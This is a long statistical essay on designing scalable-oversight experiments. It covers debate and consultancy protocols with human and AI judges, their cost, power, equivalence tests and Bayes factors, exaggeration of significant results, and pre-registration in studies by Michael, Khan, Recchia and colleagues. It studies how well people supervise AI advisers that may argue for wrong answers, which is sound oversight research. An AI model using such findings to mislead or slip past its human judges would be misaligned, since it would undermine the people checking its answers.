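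Participants spend much of their paid time on tasks other than judging. Recchia and colleagues paid each participant £18.16 to answer four questions with an AI model's help, or £4.54 per judgment. Median times were 18 minutes for the tutorial, 29 for the questions and 18 for the numeracy and reasoning tests afterwards, so judging took up less than half the session. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to get 507 usable responses. They excluded some of the others for failing an attention check or rushing, and removed some at random to balance the groups.

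Khan and colleagues spent five weeks testing prompts, debater models and word limits on human judges before their main experiment. Across the whole project, judges spent over 1,000 hours making 6,476 judgments, or a little over nine minutes each. Only 953 of those judgments came from the main experiment, so the project used more than an hour of judging for each judgment in its main result. The preparation was still worthwhile. The first four trial experiments had no word limits, and the researchers did not make debates and consultancies equally long until the sixth. Without that change, critics could have argued that debate won because its transcripts contained more text.

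### The cost of 514 judgments

Two groups of 257 make 514 judgments. Michael's two-hour estimate is for debates, but consultancies probably take about the same total time. They involve two people instead of three, but in the study by Michael and colleagues they averaged 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates. Multiplying people by rounds gives 8.0 for a consultancy and 8.1 for a debate.

If AI systems do the arguing, the only human time needed is the judge's. The table uses two estimates of that time. The estimate from Recchia and colleagues includes the tutorial and the tests, while the other is the average across all of Khan and colleagues' judgments.

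| Who argues | Human time per judgment | Source of the estimate | Human time for 514 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 hours | Julian Michael | About 1,030 hours |
| AI systems | 16 minutes | Recchia and colleagues | About 140 hours |
| AI systems | 9 minutes | Khan and colleagues | About 80 hours |

Recchia and colleagues paid roughly £17 an hour. At that rate, the version with human debaters would cost about £17,000 in wages. At the price they paid per judgment, the version with AI debaters would cost about £2,300. Neither figure includes pilots, fees for running the AI models or the researchers' time.

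All these totals assume independent judgments. If each judge makes 20 judgments under a single protocol, the design effect from the earlier example (1.95) nearly doubles the totals. The version with human debaters then takes about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person.

AI debaters also have a statistical advantage. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every judgment, so even judges who had the same question under the same protocol read different debates, and an unusually good or bad debate affected only one judgment. With human debaters, a team could save money by showing each finished debate to several judges, since another reading takes minutes and another debate takes hours. Khan and colleagues' judges did just as well when they only read debates, but a debate's flaws can affect everyone who reads it, so each additional reader adds less information.

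### More judges, more questions or more judgments per judge

Training costs the same however many questions a judge goes on to answer, which is a reason to give each judge many questions. The intraclass correlation is a reason to stop at some point and recruit someone new. If each judge works under one protocol, costs *F* to recruit and train, and costs *c* per judgment, the best value comes from

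judgments per judge = √[(F/c) × (1−ρ)/ρ]

In Recchia and colleagues' study, the fixed part of a session took 36 minutes and each question took about seven. With a ρ of 0.05, the formula puts the best number of judgments per judge at about 10. Asking each judge 10 questions instead of four would give the same precision with about 16% less participant time. The number doesn't have to be exact, since 20 questions each would still take about 6% less time than four, but 50 each would take almost 50% more. Longer training raises the best number, to about 36 if training takes 10 hours and each judgment takes nine minutes.

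Adding questions also takes time. In the earlier example, 20 judges all answer the same 50 questions, which gives the study 65% power to detect a 10-point benefit. If training a judge takes two hours, preparing a question takes 30 minutes and making a judgment takes 10 minutes, the whole study takes about 230 hours.

| Change to the study | Additional hours | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more judges | 207 | 79% |
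| 50 more questions for every judge | 192 | 84% |
| 200 more questions, with a separate set of 50 for each of five groups of judges | 100 | 84% |

The last option costs about half as much as the others because it adds no judgments, but it requires 250 questions, more than Khan and colleagues had. Their supply was small partly because all their judges answered the same questions, which limited them to one question per story. If five groups of judges each answer a different question about each story, 50 stories are enough, and no judge sees any story twice. Questions about the same story may resemble each other, so the gain in power would be somewhat smaller than in the table.

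These results depend on questions being cheap to prepare. In the original design, adding one question for everyone is a better use of money than adding one judge, as long as the question takes less than about two hours to prepare. Questions that experts have to write and check can easily take longer, in which case the money is better spent on extra judges.

### AI models as stand-in judges

Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models to cut costs and try out changes faster. They tested four judge models on nine tasks with 128 questions each, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, code, logic, general and scientific knowledge, and questions with images. The experiments took about five million calls to AI models. At nine minutes per judgment, people would need 750,000 hours to make five million judgments, although many of the calls were for writing arguments, not judging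 them.

Researchers can also reuse stories with AI judges, which retain no memory between sessions. The same judge can answer the same question under every protocol, and again whenever a prompt changes.

The five million calls still cover only 128 questions per task and four judge models. When generalizing to other questions, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 80% on a single task can extend 7 points to either side, even if the same models answer each question many times.

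Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but on questions without a hidden text, its advantage over no help depended on which model was the judge. Debate made GPT-3.5 significantly more accurate (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better without it. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the debaters, so there was no expertise gap between them.

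*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar split on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second model criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations with no effect, judges checked the solution much less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarize the criticism instead.

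### Do AI judges respond as people do?

An AI judge can be a good substitute for a person even if it is less accurate. If it were 10 percentage points less accurate under every protocol, the differences between protocols would be the same as with human judges. The substitution fails if a protocol helps the AI more or less than it helps people.

Khan and colleagues tested human and AI judges on questions about stories the judges could not read. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges were 76% and 54% accurate. Debate's advantage was therefore more than twice as large with AI judges as with humans. A team that planned a human study around the AI result would collect about 70 judgments per protocol. If the true human accuracies were 88% and 78%, that study would have only about 36% power.

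People and AI judges also differed in which debaters they found persuasive. AI judges rated Claude 2.1 as a much stronger debater than GPT-3.5, but human judges were about equally accurate with both. Some of the AI judges' weaknesses depended on their instructions. They believed invented quotations as readily as verified ones until Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompt.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%, but most AI judges did not improve. Of eight models without special instructions, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate (85% to 90%). Gemma-3-4B became significantly less accurate (72% to 48%), and the other six did not change significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, so a team using it in place of people might have wrongly concluded that debate does slight harm.

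Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges already knew most of the facts. The five commercial models scored between 85% and 93% before reading anything, so none of them could have gained the 16 points that people gained. The result is therefore weak evidence that debate cannot help AI judges, but good evidence that these models were unsuitable substitutes for people on these questions. The researchers tried to simulate ignorance by instructing models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not improved without the instruction, then improved by 10 points after a debate. If a prompt can change the result that much, an AI judge that matches human results under one prompt may not match them under another.

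Replacing human judges with AI is safer when the text is hidden from the judge, because an AI judge that has never seen the text cannot know the answer. Without help, Khan and colleagues' AI judges scored 48%, about the same as guessing. Even in this setting, AI judges are more useful for preparing a human study than for replacing it. Khan and colleagues used them to compare many debaters cheaply, then tried the promising ones on people. If a developer intends to have AI models do the judging in practice, AI judges are the right ones to test, but the results still don't show how well people would judge.

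### Correcting many AI judgments with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the two kinds of judgment without assuming that they agree. Suppose people and an AI model both judge *n* transcripts, and the AI alone judges another *N*. The estimate of human accuracy is

human accuracy on the *n* + λ × (AI accuracy on the *N* − AI accuracy on the *n*)

The part in parentheses measures whether the *n* transcripts happened to be easier or harder than usual for the AI. If the AI did better on them than on the rest, they were probably easy for people too, so the formula lowers the human figure by an amount that depends on the weight λ.

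If researchers choose the *n* transcripts at random, the part in parentheses averages zero over repeated studies. The estimate is then unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the AI is such a bad judge that the correction is useless. If people judge only the shorter or easier transcripts, the estimate may be biased.

Studies that use AI judges need human judgments under every protocol, because the gap between AI and human scores can differ between protocols. Khan and colleagues' AI judges scored 12 percentage points below people in debate but 24 points below them in consultancy. Adding 12 points to the AI scores in both protocols would give 88% for debate and 66% for consultancy. Debate's benefit would then be 22 points, more than twice the 10 points found with human judges.

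With the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × [1 − r² × N/(N+n)]

Here σ² is the variance of human judgments and *r* is the correlation between human and AI correctness on the same transcripts. Adding AI judgments can reduce the number of human judgments needed by at most a fraction r², no matter how many are added. The table applies this limit to the 257 judgments per protocol, assuming that people and the AI are each right 80% of the time and that AI judgments are unlimited.

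| Transcripts on which people and the AI choose the same answer | Correlation (r) | Human judgments needed per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0 | 257 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 221 |
| 85% | 0.53 | 185 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 136 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 74 |

Agreement of 80% reduces the number of human judgments required by only 14%, because two judges who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of transcripts even if their mistakes were unrelated. At Recchia and colleagues' price, the 14% reduction would save about £330 over the whole study, which would barely cover the cost of setting up the AI judge. Agreement of 90% would save about £1,100.

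Such high agreement may be impossible, because people's mistakes are partly unpredictable. Michael and colleagues found little sign that judgments on the same question were alike. If features of the question and the transcript explain only a fifth of the variation in human correctness, even an AI that predicted that part perfectly could reduce the number of human judgments needed by at most 20%. An AI judge that is almost always right also reduces the number little, because its accuracy hardly varies between easy and hard transcripts.

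The method also doesn't make up for a shortage of human judges. Each additional AI judgment needs its own transcript, and these cost little when AI systems debate but take hours to produce when people do. The savings are therefore largest when AI systems write the transcripts and the human judges are expensive, such as doctors or professional programmers, provided that the AI judge makes mistakes on the same transcripts as the human judges.

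## What a non-significant or barely significant result shows

When GPT-4 played the advisers in the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The difference (debate minus consultancy) is −2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −14.5 to +10.5. The interval includes zero, so this is a null result, but it also includes a 14-point loss and the 10-point benefit that the same study measured with human debaters.

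A null result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. Michael and colleagues accurately report in their results section that they did not detect a significant difference, but their introduction says "we find no difference between debate and consultancy". Someone who read only the introduction might conclude that debate between AI systems doesn't help.

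Many researchers mistakenly treat a non-significant result as a sign that the effect does not exist. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake.

### Ruling out a benefit that matters

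An experiment can't show that two protocols are exactly equally good. It can show that any difference is too small to matter, but only if the researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) gives an example from medicine, where patients mark the intensity of their back pain on a 100 mm line. The smallest effect of interest is a change of 9 mm, because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same.

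Oversight research has no agreed threshold for how large an effect must be to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking what the smallest result is that would change practice. For debate, the answer depends on how much debate costs and what else the money could buy. Majority voting added 5.5 points in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. A developer who could get that gain by hiring more raters might not bother with an expensive protocol that adds 2 points, but 2 points might be worth having if an AI opponent costs almost nothing.

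In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) proposes that when nobody can name a threshold, researchers use the smallest effect they have the resources to study reliably. This is convenient, but it gives small studies larger, more lenient thresholds. For the GPT-4 comparison, the threshold would be about 19 points. Judges could not have gained that much, since they were already at 80% with consultancy and the study's estimated ceiling was 92.5%.

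Lakens describes a standard procedure for showing that an effect is negligible, known as two one-sided tests. It reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that a meaningful difference exists and checking whether the data reject it. If Δ is the smallest effect of interest, d the measured difference and SE its standard error, the steps are:

1. Assume that debate is worse than consultancy by Δ or more. The data reject this at the 5% level if (d + Δ)/SE is above 1.645.
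2. Assume that debate is better than consultancy by Δ or more. The data reject this if (d − Δ)/SE is below −1.645.
3. If the data reject both assumptions, conclude that the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate.

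With a Δ of 10 points, the GPT-4 comparison gives a test statistic of 1.25 in the first step (p = 0.11) and −1.88 in the second (p = 0.03). The test rules out a 10-point benefit but not a 10-point loss, so it doesn't establish equivalence. It couldn't have done so at these accuracies, because the 90% interval is 21 points wide and would have to fit between −10 and +10.

Someone deciding whether to adopt debate may care only about the second step, because they would reject both useless and harmful protocols. Lakens notes that researchers can run that test alone. By that test, the GPT-4 comparison is evidence against a benefit of 10 points or more, even though the 95% interval just includes 10 points. But this result would not hold if the standard error were 14% larger, and the simple formula used to calculate it ignores differences between judges, which seem to have been large when they dealt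 with AI consultants. The same data provide very little evidence against a benefit of 5 points (p = 0.14).

The null result in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study is much more informative, because the study's data rule out even a 5-point benefit from adding arguments to quotations.

The number of judgments needed for two one-sided tests, if the protocols are in fact equally good and both have accuracy p, is

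n per group = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1−p) / Δ²

The usual 0.84 for 80% power becomes 1.28 because the test can fail if the measured difference is either too high or too low, so the 20% risk of failure is split into 10% for each. A test only for a benefit still uses 0.84. The table assumes independent judgments and 80% accuracy under both protocols.

| Smallest effect of interest | Judgments per protocol to rule out a benefit or a loss | Judgments per protocol to rule out a benefit only |
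|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 122 | 88 |
| 10 points | 274 | 198 |
| 5 points | 1,096 | 791 |
| 3 points | 3,045 | 2,198 |

Ruling out a 5-point difference takes about as many judgments as detecting a 5-point gain. If debate has a small real benefit of less than 5 points, the study needs more judgments than the table shows, because the measured difference will tend to be closer to 5 points.

### Bayes factors

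A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favor one hypothesis over another by dividing their probability under the first by their probability under the second. The observed difference of −2 points in the GPT-4 comparison is about 5.5 times as probable if debate has no effect as it is if debate adds 10 points, but only 1.7 times as probable as it is if debate adds 5 points.

Researchers usually have no single alternative in mind, so they assign probabilities to a range of possible effects. These probabilities form a prior distribution, and the choice of prior can change the result. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, compared two popular tests for a difference between proportions. The first treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each group, whatever the other group's value. The second works with log-odds and assumes that the two groups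 are probably similar. In a trial of blood-pressure treatment during pregnancy, 15 of 493 women lost their child under one regime and 13 of 488 under the other. The first test favored "no difference" by 12.3 to 1, and the second by only 1.17 to 1.

For the GPT-4 comparison, the first test gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favor of no difference, and the second gives about 2.7 to 1. Ratios between 1 and 3 are usually called weak evidence, those between 3 and 10 moderate, and those above 10 strong. Dablander and colleagues recommend the second test. Its assumption also suits oversight experiments better, because questions that are easy under consultancy will mostly be easy under debate. By that test, the GPT-4 sessions are weak evidence that debate makes no difference.

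The significant result is weak evidence too. With human debaters, the advantage of debate over consultancy had a p-value of 0.04, which many people would read as odds of 24 to 1 that the effect is real. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, cite an upper limit that holds for a wide class of prior distributions:

largest Bayes factor in favor of an effect = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

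A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the odds that an effect exists by at most about 2.5, and a p-value of 0.005 multiplies them by at most about 14. For 0.04 the limit is 2.9, so someone who thought beforehand that an effect was as likely as not should be at most 74% sure of it after seeing that result.

The two tests for proportions give even weaker evidence. On the human sessions, the first comes out almost exactly even, and the second favors a difference by about 1.9 to 1. Michael and colleagues had expected debate to do better, so one could argue for a prior that allows only a benefit from debate. That would roughly double both figures, but the evidence would still be between weak and the low end of moderate.

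### Why power computed from the result adds nothing

After a null result, researchers often calculate the study's power using the effect they have just measured. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form, so it can't be used to excuse a null result when it is low or to confirm one when it is high. For an ordinary two-sided test, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower observed power. The GPT-4 comparison has a p-value of about 0.75, which corresponds to observed power of about 6%.

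Using observed power to interpret null results also leads to a contradiction. Suppose two studies, each as precise as the GPT-4 comparison, both get null results, but one measures a gain of 2 points from debate and the other a gain of 9. Observed power is about 6% in the first and 29% in the second. A null result is usually taken as stronger evidence of no effect when power is higher, so the study that found the larger gain would be the stronger evidence that debate has no effect.

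Hoenig and Heisey make a similar objection to calculating, after a null result, which effect the study had high power to detect and treating that as an upper limit on the true effect. In their example, the measured effect is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. Although the study had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, the data don't refute a true effect of 4, because it is inside the interval. They recommend confidence intervals and equivalence tests instead.

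A power calculation made after the data are collected can be useful. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) argues against treating power analysis as always desirable before a study and always suspect afterwards. Its value depends on where the effect size comes from and what question the calculation answers. The 46% power of the human comparison assumes a gap of 10 points, almost exactly what the study measured. That figure would add nothing to the p-value of 0.04, but it is useful to anyone considering repeating the study with the same design.

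### How significant results exaggerate

In the comparison with human debaters, only measured differences above roughly 10 to 10.5 points count as significant. If the true benefit is 5 points, every significant estimate in favor of debate is at least twice the true benefit. An accurate estimate, or one that is too low, would not be significant.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this problem with an exaggeration ratio. They take a plausible true effect and the study's standard error, imagine repeating the study many times, and keep only the significant results. The ratio is the average size of those estimates divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. The table applies their method to the human comparison, using a standard error of 5.4 points.

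| True benefit of debate | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 12.7 points | 6.4 | 15% |
| 5 points | 15% | 13.3 points | 2.7 | 1% |
| 10 points | 46% | 14.6 points | 1.5 | Under 0.1% |
| 15 points | 80% | 16.9 points | 1.1 | Under 0.1% |

The average significant estimate hardly changes as the true benefit rises from 2 points to 10, so a significant result from this design gives little information about how large the benefit is. With 80% power, significant estimates exaggerate the benefit only slightly. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%.

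The true effect in such a calculation has to come from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time and other parents 48% of the time (p = 0.015). Earlier research on births had found that most influences shift the proportion of girls by around 1 percentage point or less. If the true effect were 1 point, significant estimates from this survey would be eight times too large on average, and about one in five would have the wrong sign. Using the measured 8 points as the true effect would have made the study look sound.

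Statisticians disagree about how useful these ratios are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that the wrong-direction rate is conceptually incoherent and that researchers could learn the same lesson from the smallest difference that reaches significance. Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculations to others, although he rarely needs them himself because he doesn't select results by significance. Both approaches lead to the same caution about the human comparison. The significance threshold shows that an estimated benefit of 5 points could not be significant with this design, and the exaggeration ratio shows how far off a significant estimate would be on average.

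The ratio of 2.7 describes all the significant results that the design could produce if the true benefit were 5 points. The actual estimate, about 10.5 points before rounding, was close to the smallest that could count as significant, so it would be about twice a true benefit of 5 points. The best outside evidence suggests less exaggeration. Khan and colleagues also measured a 10-point advantage, and their smaller experiments found differences in the same direction. Their debaters were AI models, so this is an imperfect guide to debates between people, but it makes a true benefit of around 10 points more believable than the p-value of 0.04 does by itself.

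### The dispute over p = 0.04

In November 2023, habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the study on the AI Alignment Forum, and a reader responded that it was in effect a negative result. The reader objected to the abstract's description of debate as "promising" and suspected that academic incentives would have led the researchers to present any finding favorably. Only one pair of the study's four conditions differed significantly in accuracy (p = 0.04), and the reader doubted that this difference would survive a correction for multiple tests. The reader was not optimistic about debate but had still expected a larger effect.

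Julian Michael replied that he sincerely considered the result positive. He wrote that the comparison with human debaters was the primary endpoint, the main comparison the study was meant to test, because the researchers expected the results of debate and consultancy to diverge as debaters got stronger. They had not corrected for multiple tests. He wished they had more data, but collecting it took a lot of time and effort. He added that the benefit of debate should grow with the expertise gap, which in this study was only knowledge of a story that takes half an hour to read. Consultancy was also a fairly strong baseline, since a persistent judge could keep questioning the consultant.

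The accusation of spin is the weakest part of the criticism. As another commenter pointed out, some of the same researchers had already published two papers whose titles say that debate does not help. This also makes exaggeration somewhat less worrying, because significant results mislead most when researchers leave the non-significant ones unpublished.

Calling the result negative is also wrong, although the reader was right that the evidence for a benefit is weak. A negative result would have to rule out benefits large enough to matter. The 95% interval for the advantage of debate runs from about zero to 21 points, so it rules out almost nothing except harm.

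Michael's point about cost explains why the sample was small, but it doesn't make the result any more certain. If he is right about the expertise gap, the study underestimates how much debate would help in realistic conditions, where the gap is larger. But the study did not vary the gap, so its data can't support that prediction, and someone could use the same argument to excuse almost any disappointing result. Testing the prediction would require an experiment in which some judges know much less than others.

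He had stronger evidence when he described the result as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Debates took fewer rounds than consultancies (p < 0.0001), and their judges saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. The evidence that debates were shorter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their judges were more accurate. A protocol that gets judges to the same accuracy in fewer rounds would be useful even if the true gain in accuracy were small.

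A second author argued that most mistakes in debates were avoidable, and that more careful judges could reach at least 90% accuracy. As evidence, he cited his and Michael's perfect record as debate judges. But without their 36 debates, debate's lead over consultancy falls to about 6 points and is no longer significant. Removing the two best judges after seeing the results would be unfair to debate, especially since the consultancy figure still includes any sessions they judged. Still, the headline result depends heavily on two people who helped design the study, and their success doesn't show that other judges could be trained to match it.

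Michael's point about the primary endpoint is a good answer to the worry about multiple tests if the researchers chose that endpoint before seeing any results. But they added consultancy partway through the study, and readers have only the researchers' account of when they chose the endpoint.

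## Pre-registration and power analysis: what they fixed and what they missed

Pre-registration would have shown when Michael and colleagues chose their main comparison. Researchers who pre-register a study post a dated public plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework before collecting data. The plan lists their hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding participants, statistical tests and stopping point, so readers can check the finished paper against it. This helps keep the false-positive rate at 5%, because researchers who choose among several exclusion rules, outcomes and stopping points after seeing the data have several chances to get a significant result.

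Researchers use a power analysis before a study to calculate how many judges and questions they need to detect an effect of a stated size. A formula is enough for simple comparisons. When the same judges answer many questions, researchers can instead simulate the study many times and count how often the planned test gives a significant result.

Pre-registration and power analysis don't by themselves give a study any power. A design with 154 debates and 96 consultancies has 46% power to detect a 10-point benefit whether or not the researchers pre-register it. A power analysis helps only if the researchers collect as much data as it shows they need, and its result applies only to the test they calculated it for.

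A power analysis also depends on a guess at the effect size, and a pilot study is a poor source for that guess. If the true accuracies are 74% and 84%, a pilot with 20 judgments per protocol measures the gap with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so it could easily suggest a gain of 20 points or none. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a study in a neighboring field, pre-registered that pilot results would determine its sample size, but the pilot effects were close to zero, and detecting effects that small would have taken an unrealistic number of people. The researchers instead chose a sample that could detect a difference large enough to matter, and used equivalence tests to check whether they could rule out larger ones. They would have avoided the problem if they had started from the smallest effect of interest.

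Recchia and colleagues pre-registered two oversight experiments and did a power analysis for each. Both experiments gave null results when they compared protocols, but only the second null result is informative.

### The small study that came first

Recchia and colleagues wanted to understand an encouraging result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable AI model just by chatting with it. On exam questions, the four judges they kept averaged 75% with the model's help and 57% without it, while the model alone scored 66% at best. On story questions with a five-minute limit, the corresponding figures were 77%, 49% and 67%.

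Four judges and 100 questions per condition are enough to detect gains as large as 18 and 28 points. A more obvious weakness is that Bowman and colleagues removed the best judge from each task after seeing the scores, which they acknowledge made it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help. But this can't explain the result, because even if the removed judges had scored the same with the model as without it, the average gains over all five judges would still have been about 15 and 23 points. An exclusion rule fixed in advance, such as a maximum score on separate practice questions, would have avoided the issue.

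The meaning of the gains is less certain. Bowman and colleagues described judges cross-examining the model, asking it for specific facts and restarting conversations to see whether its answers changed. These habits would be useful for overseeing more capable systems. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and suggested that judges used a simpler strategy on the exam questions, giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy stops being useful once the model knows everything the judge knows.

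A rough calculation shows it could have been enough. If unaided judges knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, they would score 57%. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they did not know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions (its accuracy when asked directly), they would score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured. This estimate is probably too high, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard.

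The transcripts give some support to this explanation. Judges sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong (p = 0.013). The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model (3.6 against 5.8 messages, p < 0.001). It did not appear on the story questions, where judges had no knowledge of their own to rely on.

But hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model was useless. The tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent, although they came from four people and 100 questions. The original result might not remain significant after correcting for this, though the replication result is more secure.

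### Study 1: enough power for one comparison

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that judges would know little about. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each of 192 judges answered one two-option question on each topic, for a total of 768 judgments. Judges first gave a probability for each answer, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and revised their probabilities. The researchers told judges that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose the questions so that each judge received three the model answered correctly and one it got wrong.

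Half the judges also read model-written arguments for both answers before the chat, which resembles a one-turn debate. The experiment therefore compared two protocols, and also compared assisted judges with the model alone.

The power analysis covered only the comparison with the model. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 judges would give 85% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 4 percentage points in this study. (The usual formula gives 79% for a two-sided test and 87% for a one-sided test.) They predicted that judges working with the model would score higher than the model alone, which scored 75%. The judges scored 71% (95% interval 68% to 74%), significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer (p = 0.007).

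That test gave a clear result because it compared the average of all 192 judges with a fixed number. Comparing the two protocols is harder, since each group has only 96 judges and both averages vary by chance. The standard error is twice as large, about 2.9 points instead of 1.5, so the minimum detectable effect at 80% power rises to 0.4 standard deviations, or about 8 points.

Judges who read both arguments scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%. The 95% interval around this 4-point difference runs from about −2 to +10 points. If 4 points is the true benefit, the study had only a 28% chance of detecting it. For 80% power, it would have needed about 785 judges, four times as many as it had.

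Three of the eight pre-registered hypotheses were about the protocols and predicted that the arguments would help, but none of the three was supported. The accuracy hypothesis was about how much judges improved from before the chat to after it. Comparing gains adds the noise in judges' first guesses, so the minimum detectable effect was even larger than 8 points unless first and final accuracy were closely correlated. The plan listed both the hypotheses and the sample size, but readers would have had to calculate the minimum detectable effect to notice the problem.

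In the conference version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues summarize the experiment by comparing each group with the model. Judges without the arguments were significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003), while judges with them were not (p = 0.37). This difference in significance is not evidence that the arguments helped, and Recchia and colleagues report that they did not observe benefits. The interval is compatible with a large benefit or a small loss.

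### The statistical plan and an unplanned finding

Recchia and colleagues pre-registered mixed-effects models with effects for judges, questions, several test scores and the topic. But the two models of accuracy failed to converge, and two of the others gave singular fits, meaning that the software could not properly estimate some of the variation. This is unsurprising with four answers per judge and about four per question. Alongside the planned models, the researchers reported simpler ones that leave out the effects for judges and questions, and so treat repeated answers as independent.

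The plan also mistakenly grouped judges within protocols as a random effect, although protocol was already a fixed effect in nearly all the models. Recchia and colleagues corrected this, explained why in an appendix, and found that it made no meaningful difference to any result. Simulating the planned analysis would probably have exposed the convergence failures, and perhaps this mistake too, before any judge took part.

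The most promising finding came from an unplanned analysis. On the questions that the model got wrong, judges who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). Each judge had one such question, and 72 of the 192 judges answered it correctly. With 96 answers in each group, a p-value below 0.001 requires an accuracy gap of roughly 23 percentage points by the simple formula for comparing two proportions.

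Such a large benefit could still have gone unnoticed in the overall comparison. The model's answer was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 23-point gain on those would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points. The study had roughly an even chance of detecting a gain of that size.

However, Recchia and colleagues labeled the analysis exploratory, and a pre-registered test of a closely related idea found no significant effect. They had predicted that judges with the arguments would be better at following the model when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong (p = 0.48), but the test had little power because it concerned an interaction. Judges with the arguments moved less toward the model's answer overall, which helps when the model is wrong but could hurt when it is right.

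Testing this finding properly would require more questions on which the model is wrong. Ordinary consultancy provides equal amounts of right and wrong advice. Recchia and colleagues instead gave judges a model that is usually right, because that is closer to how people use AI. As a result, only 192 of the 768 judgments concerned the errors that oversight is supposed to catch.

### Study 2: a more precise null result

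The second experiment had fewer judges but many more judgments. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a miniature version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for a total of about 5,100 judgments. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the judges also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

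This time, the power analysis covered the comparison between protocols. The researchers used a simulation to estimate that 106 judges would give 90% power to detect an improvement of 4 correct answers out of 48, or about 8 percentage points. They also cut the hypotheses from eight to three, partly to reduce the risk of false positives. All three concerned the difference between the groups, and the main test of each was a simple t-test.

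Accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them (p = 0.19). The standard deviations across judges were 6 and 4 points, while the planned power implies that the simulation assumed about 13. The standard error of the difference was therefore about 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +1, which rules out a benefit of 2 points or more for these 48 questions.

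The small spread probably reflects how closely judges followed the model. Someone who always accepted its answer would score exactly 75%, and a group that did so would have no spread. Ten other people did the task with web searches alone, and they also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 judges in the main experiment, so it was possible to do much better than 75%. Ten people are too few to tell whether seeing the model's answer helped or hurt on average, and Recchia and colleagues had not pre-registered this group.

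The study had high power, but experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions about answers it had got wrong were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. The null result is therefore strong evidence against this particular kind of help but weak evidence about better versions of it. In the conference paper, Recchia and colleagues add that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

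The interval also applies only to the study's 48 questions. If the benefit varied across questions by 20 points, as in the earlier worked example, the standard error for new questions would be about 3 points and the interval would run from about −7 to +5. The simulation, as described, estimated power for a t-test on each judge's total score, which does not account for a new sample of questions. The model was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, so the study gives limited information about when judges can catch its mistakes.

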